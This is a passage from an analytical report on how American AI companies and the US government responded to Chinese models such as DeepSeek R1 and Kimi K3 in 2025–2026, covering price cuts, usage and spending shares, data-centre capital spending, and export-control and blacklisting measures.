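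The cheaper Chinese models that came before K3 are a more likely cause. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), costs $4.40 per million output tokens, which is less than Luna's old price but far more than its new one. NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%* names GLM-5.2 as a source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and gentic.news relays a Wall Street Journal report from June that OpenAI was already considering steep cuts. OpenAI would therefore probably have cut prices without K3, which at most affected the date, but it may not have done so without Chinese competition in general.

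OpenAI's own explanation is efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how engineers used Sol to rewrite the low-level software that runs the model, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. Sol's experiments also raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%, partly through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

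This explanation fits Terra's price cut much better than Luna's. If the two gains are separate and combine fully, they lower serving costs by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), which more than covers Terra's 20% price cut. Luna's price fell by 80%, so the new price covers the new cost only if the old price was at least about three and a half times the old cost. Otherwise, OpenAI is selling Luna at a loss or made other savings that it did not quantify. It does mention better routing of requests and "years of improvements".

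Efficiency explains how OpenAI could afford a cut, but competition better explains why it passed the savings on to customers so soon. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that companies often wait months after a launch before cutting. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an analysis of prices since 2020, finds that the price of cheap models has halved about every 1.1 years, and that of mid-range models about every 1.55 years. On those trends, Luna would have needed two and a half years to get 80% cheaper, and Terra about six months to get 20% cheaper. Prices move in jumps, so any single cut is bound to look extreme against a smooth trend, but Luna's is well outside it.

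The same analysis finds almost no steady trend for flagship models, whose prices depend heavily on how much reasoning they do. OpenAI also left Sol's price unchanged. There are fewer substitutes at Sol's level than among cheap models, where OpenAI faces several Chinese companies as well as Google and Microsoft. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that Microsoft, long OpenAI's closest partner, now openly promotes its own models as the cheaper choice. This pattern fits the model of Aghion and colleagues fairly well, since firms' profits are thinnest where they are level with each other.

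### Anthropic's cancelled price rise

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, in June 2026 at an introductory price of $2/$10, and planned to raise it to $3/$15 on 1 September. On 10 August, eleven days after OpenAI's cut, Anthropic made the lower price permanent. The planned increase would have put Sonnet 5's price well above Terra's. Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not reply when The Stack, a technology news site, asked for one.

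Willison found that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3/$15. With the cancelled rise to $3/$15, customers would have paid about 30% more for the same document than they did with Sonnet 4.6. At $2/$10, they pay about 13% less.

The most natural explanation of Anthropic's decision is an American price cut two weeks before it, but there is also evidence of an earlier cause. In June, a month before K3, Anthropic dropped an unpopular change to how it billed developers. The Decoder thought that a looming price war with OpenAI and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public had probably played a part. Both companies were watching Chinese prices as well as each other's, so nobody outside can separate the two motives.

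### Price wars inside China

Chinese developers have cut prices much more in competition with each other than American developers have in competition with them. In late May 2026, DeepSeek cut its prices, and Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99%. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tencent then cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of a newly released series, and Alibaba offered 50% off its newest model for a summer shopping festival. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a small video model at half the price of its standard one. Analysts at Bank of America attributed the competition to "limited capability gaps" between the companies, which corresponds to the level state of the two-firm model, with a few more firms.

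Rivals had also cut prices in May 2024, after DeepSeek released a cheap model called V2. ByteDance undercut the market, Alibaba lowered one price by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates a break in the worldwide price trend to the same month, when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The timing suggests that the Chinese price cuts contributed to the break, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o that May at half the price of its predecessor, so the break may have had more than one cause.

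None of these price cuts passes the counterfactual test as a reply to the United States, because the companies were competing for Chinese customers. The cuts still affect American companies. When Xiaomi lowers a price to beat Tencent, any developer in California who can use the model gets that price too, and American companies have to compete with it.

### Usage and spending

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, publishes data on which models its customers use. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that US companies sent through it. From 8 February 2026 the share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%, according to Quartz (2026). By late July it was about 60%, according to Bloomberg figures cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The two counts overlap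 in early July and don't agree, so the size of the last jump is uncertain, but most of the shift clearly came before K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by 18 July the five most used models were all Chinese and open-weight.

Spending is distributed quite differently from usage. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that eight of the ten most used models in August were Chinese, but Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly thirty kinds of task. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, open-weight models receive only about 15% of spending, and their share of tokens overstates their economic weight about threefold. A commentary in Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending. On those figures, Anthropic's customers pay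 about seven times as much per token as other companies' customers.

Price explains much of the difference. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal intelligence. Two companies with the same number of tokens can therefore have revenues that differ by a factor of ten. Neither the 60% nor the 15% alone proves whether America is losing the market. Tokens are a better guide to whose models developers are building on, and revenue is a better guide to who can pay for the next training run.

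OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service built for switching between models. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their purchases don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Ramp, which handles company spending, has data on more of those purchases. Fortune (2026) reports from Ramp's data that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate AI purchases by American businesses, with "at least a minor shift" towards Chinese models.

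### What the cut did to OpenAI's share and revenue

Whether a price cut raises revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, an 80% cut multiplies usage by five and leaves revenue unchanged. If elasticity is above 1, revenue grows. The belief that cheaper AI will raise total spending on AI is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited it in January 2025 when DeepSeek's prices frightened investors.

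Estimates of how much usage responds to price differ widely. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. But it compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, meaning that revenue stays roughly the same after a price cut, and conclude that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited.

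The July cuts are a rough natural experiment because Sol's price did not change. During the discounts, daily use of Luna on OpenRouter rose 13.8-fold, Terra 5.6-fold and Sol 1.1-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts &amp; Jevons Paradox*. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.6 for Luna and nearly 8 for Terra, which can't be the effect of Terra's 20% cut alone. Both models were only weeks old, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that new models gain users quickly before their usage settles within weeks. OpenRouter dates the discounts from 27 July to 14 August, but OpenAI gives a start date of 30 July, so the marketplace's terms may have differed from the list price.

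OpenRouter reports that OpenAI took most of its extra share from other developers, and that nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model stayed. That category includes Anthropic and Google as well as Moonshot and DeepSeek. If much of the share came from Anthropic, the price cut did little for the American position against China, even if it worked well for OpenAI.

Taken at face value, Luna's numbers mean that revenue from the model on OpenRouter rose about 2.8-fold while the number of tokens to serve rose 13.8-fold. Even with serving costs down 30% per token, the total cost of serving them would be almost ten times higher. OpenAI would then earn more from Luna than before only if serving had originally cost less than about a fifth of the old price. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing,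 and that wider use brings in the revenue and the knowledge of demand that justify further investment. That could well be right over several years, because customers need time to redesign their work around a cheap model, which short-run estimates miss. But the gains would have to be large to pay for the data centres that OpenAI has ordered.

The cheapest models have since become even cheaper. Willison lists Luna's successor in the GPT-6 family and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10/$0.50 each, at most half Luna's July price. But Google plans to double the prices of two of its more capable Gemini 4 models on 1 December.

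## Capital spending as the slow reply

A price cut reaches customers the same day, but a decision to spend more on data centres may take two or three years to produce a better model. Companies make that investment largely because models have tended to improve with more computing power. If a rival's advance changes what a company builds, the effect will last much longer than that of a price cut but will be much harder to detect.

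### From a budget to a model

A board first approves a budget for capital expenditure, or capex. Managers then order chips, look for a site with enough land, and apply for building permits and a grid connection. Builders put up the halls, and technicians install servers, networks and cooling. Epoch AI allows about 150 days for the installation after the roof goes on. Researchers can then start training, refining and testing a model, which takes months more. Some steps overlap, since a company can order chips before it has a building for them, and large campuses open one hall at a time.

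How long it all takes depends mostly on size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips from a cloud company | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
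| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By these figures, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year, though Epoch says it may add only a few months.

Actual build times vary a good deal. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus 1, a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis, in 122 days, although others had told it to expect two years. Quartz (2026) reported that its successor, Colossus 2, was on course to reach a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, within 12 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for sites of that size. The range is measured from the first work on the ground shown by satellite images or permits, so it leaves out the time a company spent choosing the site and queuing for power.

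OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is nearer the middle of that range. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its cost at $32 billion. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and half of the planned 1.2 gigawatts was running by April 2026. By November the computing hardware alone could draw about 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling would bring the total close to the full 1.2 gigawatts, roughly two and a half years after work began.

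R1 and Kimi K3 came out just under 18 months apart. A company that broke ground on a site like Abilene the day R1 came out would probably still have been waiting for the first half when K3 was released.

### The plans of early 2025

Several very large spending plans became public within five weeks of R1's release on 20 January 2025, but they may not have been a reply to it. The last column of this table shows what each company had already made public before the release.

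| Date | Company | Plan | Days after R1 | Public before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft | about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 | −17 | the whole plan |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | Stargate, $500 billion over four years | 1 | construction at Abilene |
| 24 January | Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | 4 | that spending would grow significantly |
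| 4 February | Alphabet | about $75 billion in 2025 | 15 | that spending would rise |
| 6 February | Amazon | about $100 billion in 2025 | 17 | that spending would rise |
| 24 February | Alibaba | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years | 35 | no comparable figure |

Microsoft's plan is the simplest case, since the company published it in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) more than two weeks before R1's release. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft was short of cloud capacity in 2024 and had already nearly doubled its quarterly capital investment to $20 billion that autumn. On 29 January 2025, two days after the market fall, Microsoft reported $22.6 billion for the following quarter and expected to spend about the same in each of the next two.

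Stargate can't have been a response to R1 either, because it was announced only a day after R1's release, and a $500 billion venture takes longer than that to assemble. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners promised to begin deploying $100 billion immediately and said construction was already under way in Texas. Much of the rest had only been announced. Months later, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* relayed a report that the joint venture had not yet signed any contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

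By April 2026 the plans were much firmer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total. Only 0.6 gigawatts was running, all of it at Abilene, where work had begun months before the Stargate announcement. Work at the other six sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and five of those should be complete at the end of 2028. OpenAI and its partners could have taken R1 into account when they chose those six sites, but they had already promised more campuses in the original announcement.

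Meta's announcement came on the Friday before the market fall. Mark Zuckerberg may well have known about R1 by then, since Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Meta's engineers studying DeepSeek that weekend. But four days is very little time to draw up a budget of that size, and Meta had told investors the previous October to expect significant growth.

Alphabet and Amazon are better candidates, because they published their figures after the fall. Amazon had spent $26.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024, or $105 billion a year at that pace, so its $100 billion plan roughly continued its existing spending. Alphabet's figure of $75 billion surprised Wall Street, where analysts had expected about $58 billion, but it matched what the company had said before R1. Its finance chief had said in October that spending would rise by a smaller percentage in 2025 than in 2024. Spending grew by 63% in 2024, and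 $75 billion meant growth of 43% in 2025.

It is harder to tell whether Alibaba was responding to a rival country. Its planned spending exceeded everything it had spent on cloud and AI in the previous ten years, so something had probably changed. But R1 was a Chinese model, and its popularity gave Chinese cloud companies more customers. If Alibaba was responding to a foreign move, Stargate is the more likely one.

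### Whether cheaper models need fewer chips

R1 could also have reduced spending. According to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak*, investors in January 2025 believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 for about $6 million on older chips, and they asked whether every company needed tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest ones. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value, though the Nasdaq 100 recovered within days.

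The executives who were buying the chips mostly argued that cheaper AI would increase demand. Satya Nadella's appeal to the Jevons paradox was the best-known example. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in February that he had never seen cheaper technology lead to lower total spending on it. Zuckerberg was more cautious, saying it was too early to know what R1 meant for capex, but he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. All three had just asked shareholders to accept record budgets, so they had little choice but to defend the spending. The fact that none of them cut it is more informative than what they said.

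The companies spent more than they had planned, and raised their plans again in 2026. The table gives capex in billions of dollars. Microsoft's 2025 figures are for its financial year to June 2025, and its original plan covered only AI data centres, so its planned and actual spending are not strictly comparable. The 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX*, a commentator's quarterly tally (Fitzgerald 2026).

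| Company | First plan for 2025 | Spent in 2025 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in July | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 131 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 75 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 88 | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

R1 may have contributed indirectly to the increases during 2025 because it popularized reasoning models, which use far more computing power per answer. Sherwood News reports that xAI and Google soon offered reasoning models too. But OpenAI had released its first one, o1, in September 2024, so the industry was already going that way. R1 probably made little or no difference to the budgets that companies announced in early 2025. Its effect on the later increases is impossible to separate from ordinary growth in demand for cloud computing.

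### Kimi K3 and the 2026 budgets

The four companies in the table together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their July spending plans were all higher than their January ones, and K3 came out in mid-July. Here too, the timing reflects when companies report their results, and part of the increase came before K3. Alphabet's forecast had already reached $190 billion before its July results, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

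The October plans are a better test, because the companies had by then had three months to react to K3. The combined total barely moved, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". K3 does not seem to have affected these budgets.

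Semiconductor stocks fell sharply after Kimi K3's release, as they had after R1. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports renewed doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, although analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising. One reason was K3's size. According to Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and occupies about 1.4 terabytes of memory even after compression. It uses only a small share of its parameters for each task, which saves computation, but the servers have to hold all of them in memory.

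Moonshot stopped accepting new customers two days after K3's launch because it couldn't keep up with demand, according to the German market report *Aktien von NVIDIA, Micron & Co* (2026). Some analysts took this as proof that cheap models increase the need for chips. It is better evidence than anything an executive said about the Jevons paradox, but still not very strong. Moonshot has far fewer chips than an American cloud company and would run out sooner, and some of its new customers had presumably switched from other providers, so not all of their demand for chips was new.

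### What holds the spending back

Electricity is the hardest limit to overcome. A developer typically needs 18 to 36 months to build a data centre, whereas grid projects take 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026). *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity that companies worldwide plan to open by 2030. Companies can generate their own power, but the wait for new gas turbines is 4 to 7 years. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will rely on their own gas plants, which saves time but probably costs more.

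Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, explain why companies accept the extra cost. They take the lifetime cost of each unit of electricity and add the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits for power. An invented example shows how much the second part matters. Suppose 100,000 chips could each earn $2 an hour. A year's delay then costs about $1.75 billion in revenue. Newkirk and colleagues put the peak load of such a site at about 131 megawatts, so paying 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour would cost at most $57 million a year. The company could pay that premium for thirty years before it had lost as much as it would from one year of waiting. (The real loss would be smaller, because a company that expects a delay can also put off buying the chips.)

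When delay is included, on-site solar panels and batteries that supply the data centre directly, without conversion to alternating current, become the cheapest of the modelled options in 85% of American locations. The share drops to 55% if gas plants arrive faster than they do now. A company with enough money can therefore start somewhat sooner, but *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) still puts an off-grid start at about 24 months.

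Memory chips are also scarce. Hood expects Microsoft's capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory and storage will cost more. Some of the growth in these budgets therefore pays for higher prices on the same equipment, so an 84% rise in spending means a smaller rise in computing power.

Investors have begun to object. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which is the cash left after running costs and capex, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet lost about 13% of its market value in one day after publishing its results, although slower search growth was also to blame. The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)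 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. For 2027, it cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion in capex by the largest cloud companies, about $163 billion more than the cash they will bring in.

Lenders still seem willing to lend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a study of Anthropic's expansion in which a researcher concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Alphabet's finances are also very different from those of a company that depends on selling access to models.

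Price cuts make data centres harder to pay for. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and network equipment, which last around six years, and the rest on data centres, which last 7 to 40. If Abilene's $32 billion is split the same way and its buildings last 20 years, the site loses about $4 billion of its value every year, not counting electricity or staff. The efficiency gains OpenAI has quantified make up for only part of the revenue lost to an 80% price cut like its July one. A company that responds to a cheap Chinese model by cutting prices may therefore have less money to build data centres in response to the next one.

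### Mobilisation without a government budget

American companies are moving resources into AI on a scale normally expected only from a government. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres and computing equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Congress didn't have to vote on this spending or raise taxes for it. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate as a way to "protect the national security of America and its allies". On this view, companies mobilise resources themselves, and the country gets the computing power it would need against a rival without waiting for a government budget.

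But companies build to earn a profit, and the national argument often comes afterwards. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* argues that chief executives have a clear financial interest in talking up the race, and treats Stargate as one of the rewards. The dates above lend this some support. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was already warning about Chinese competition when he announced the $80 billion plan, before DeepSeek released R1 (Fortune, 2025). China's progress may have helped the companies justify budgets they had already approved because of customer demand.

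A data centre is just as useful when it is built for profit, but the motive matters when profit and the national interest conflict, most obviously in a downturn. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer scaling up in steps and checking the returns at each one, which gives them regular opportunities to stop. Meta has cut back in a similar way before. In October 2022 it planned to spend $34–39 billion in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. It spent $28 billion, even though ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime. Shareholders usually won't keep building at a loss, though a government that feared a rival might.

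Cutting back would take longer now because the companies have committed to so many purchases in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for the year. Some of that covers energy and inventory for resale, and companies can renegotiate contracts, but a downturn in 2027 would probably reduce new orders well before it stopped construction.

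The capacity may also end up in another country. Microsoft promised only that "more than half" of its $80 billion would go to the United States, so tens of billions could go elsewhere. All seven Stargate sites are American, but OpenAI has already dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, choosing to put that capacity in other locations instead. The United States lost nothing in that case because Microsoft took over a 900-megawatt site next door, but in a general downturn there might be no other company that wants the power.

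## How fast governments moved in the same episodes

A government can bar its own staff from using a foreign model within days of its release. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the US military's networks, began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release and three days before OpenAI launched o3-mini. Measures affecting Chinese developers or American businesses took far longer, and officials dropped several before the public heard of them.

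### Washington after R1

On 27 January 2025, the day of the market fall, President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). That left the response largely to companies, as the privately funded Stargate had done six days earlier. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed that R1 proved the president right to rescind Joe Biden's rules on AI safety. Trump also threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips that day. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, saw a "clear tension" between the tariffs and the goal of building more data centres, which they would make much more expensive.

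Governments banned DeepSeek from official devices almost at once. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department among the federal bodies that barred it. Virginia became the third state to do so on 11 February, after Texas and New York, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Its governor's order covered state devices, contractors' use of state equipment, and the state's wireless networks. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service the same month.

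These bans were quick because the officials who ordered them already controlled the devices. The officials also didn't need to know how good R1 was, since they were worried that the app sent users' data to China. The bans pass the counterfactual test because officials wouldn't have blocked the app if nobody had been using it. But banning it from official phones protects the government's data and has no effect on the gap between American and Chinese models.

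Lawmakers from both parties in Congress also moved early, backing a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a Senate version that would have given the White House budget office 60 days after enactment just to write the standards for removing DeepSeek.

The Department of Homeland Security did not issue a general order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek until 24 July 2026, 550 days after R1's release. It acted under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, following a recommendation from a council of agencies. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department made the order public on 19 October, 87 days after the secretary signed it. The department's main reasons included the storage of user data in China, which had already worried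 officials in February 2025.

### Chip rules and the Action Plan

The US tightened its restrictions on chip sales after R1, then loosened them. Biden had already tightened them just before leaving office, with a "diffusion rule" that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. On 9 April 2025, 79 days after R1, Trump's administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The government reversed that decision in July.

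In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then. A timeline that stopped in April 2025 would include the government's tightening of controls within three months of a Chinese advance but miss its later decision to offer China better chips than the one it had restricted.

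Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, four days before the market fall, and gave officials 180 days to write it. The White House published it on 23 July, about when it would have come out without R1. The Washington Times (2025) presents the plan as the administration's answer to Chinese competition, and R1 may have influenced its contents, which include support for American open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and a request for government tests of Chinese ones. That request led to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September. Most of the plan consists of recommendations to agencies, so in terms of the four stages it is closer to a statement than a commitment.

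### Four measures that officials dropped

The administration also considered tougher steps in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four, one of which involved the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four.

| Measure considered in 2025 | Who considered it | Nearest equivalent by the end of November 2026 |
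|---|---|---|
| Put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List | Commerce Department | An interagency panel approved DeepSeek's listing, but the administration held off |
| Publish an advisory on threats from Chinese AI developers | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | An advisory on the copying of American models |
| Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability | White House | Talks about making companies disclose their use of Chinese models |
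| Write supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Commerce Department | The order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies |

Axios relies on unnamed sources, at least some of whom were probably parties to the dispute. Later events support part of its account. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a multi-agency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

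In Schweller's terms, officials chose not to react, because they had specific proposals and turned them down. It is less clear whether this was also underbalancing. All four measures would have made Chinese models harder to use or sell in the United States, but none would have produced a better American one. An official could reasonably have concluded that the measures would do more harm to the American start-ups that rely on cheap Chinese models than to DeepSeek.

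### The week after Kimi K3

US officials spoke out much sooner after K3's release on 16 July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. He also alleged that the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used additional computing power in Thailand, according to Singh in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance comes from distillation and attributes it to changes in the model's design.

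Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote the same day that if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the US trade representative and a senior State Department official made similar accusations. The officials avoided condemning open models in general. Kratsios praised distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models, but objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale.

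By 23 July the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips. That day the American and British test institutes published a joint assessment that found K3's hacking skills well behind those of the leading models.

None of this was binding. Kratsios had already accused China of "industrial scale" theft from American AI developers in April. He could respond to K3 in six days partly because he had the argument ready, much as OpenAI could launch o3-mini quickly because the model was ready.

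### The retreat in August

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then spent several weeks debating tougher measures with Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. These included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. Officials also discussed new Commerce Department rules and which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

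The administration backed off after much of Silicon Valley objected, and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. By then OpenAI had cut its prices, on 30 July, and Anthropic had cancelled its planned price rise.

### September to the start of December

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

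The agencies asked American AI companies, rather than other parts of the government, to do most of the work. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists three requests: to get better at spotting suspicious accounts and prompts, to subtly alter answers when they suspect copying, and to share more intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers. An advisory like this gives official backing to the American companies' own defences but creates no new penalty for the Chinese firms it names.

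The hard measures came in November. On the 15th, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on "remote access", which means renting advanced chips in someone else's data centre. American rules had long stopped Chinese companies from buying these chips, but not from renting them in other countries. The new rule requires a licence for large rentals outside the United States. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1% of the size of xAI's first Colossus cluster.

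The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. It took effect on 19 November, 126 days after K3's release. Data centres already serving Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain licences, so some of its effect won't come until February 2027.

Within the week, on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. It ended an inquiry that had begun in April, well before K3. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models throughout the federal government and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

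On 23 November the Commerce Department added several Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including the data-centre operator Megaspeed and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the subsidiary's listing "erroneous", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, a Bloomberg report. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was on the November list.

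The practical effect of that listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because a Taiwanese company makes most of them and Commerce had left out a designation that extends controls to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already controls advanced chips wherever they are made, and that listed companies face a presumption that the government will refuse them a licence. The second argument seems stronger for the most advanced chips, though less so for weaker ones.

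Officials were still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

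In early December, members of Congress were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not yet passed them.

### What brought about the November rule

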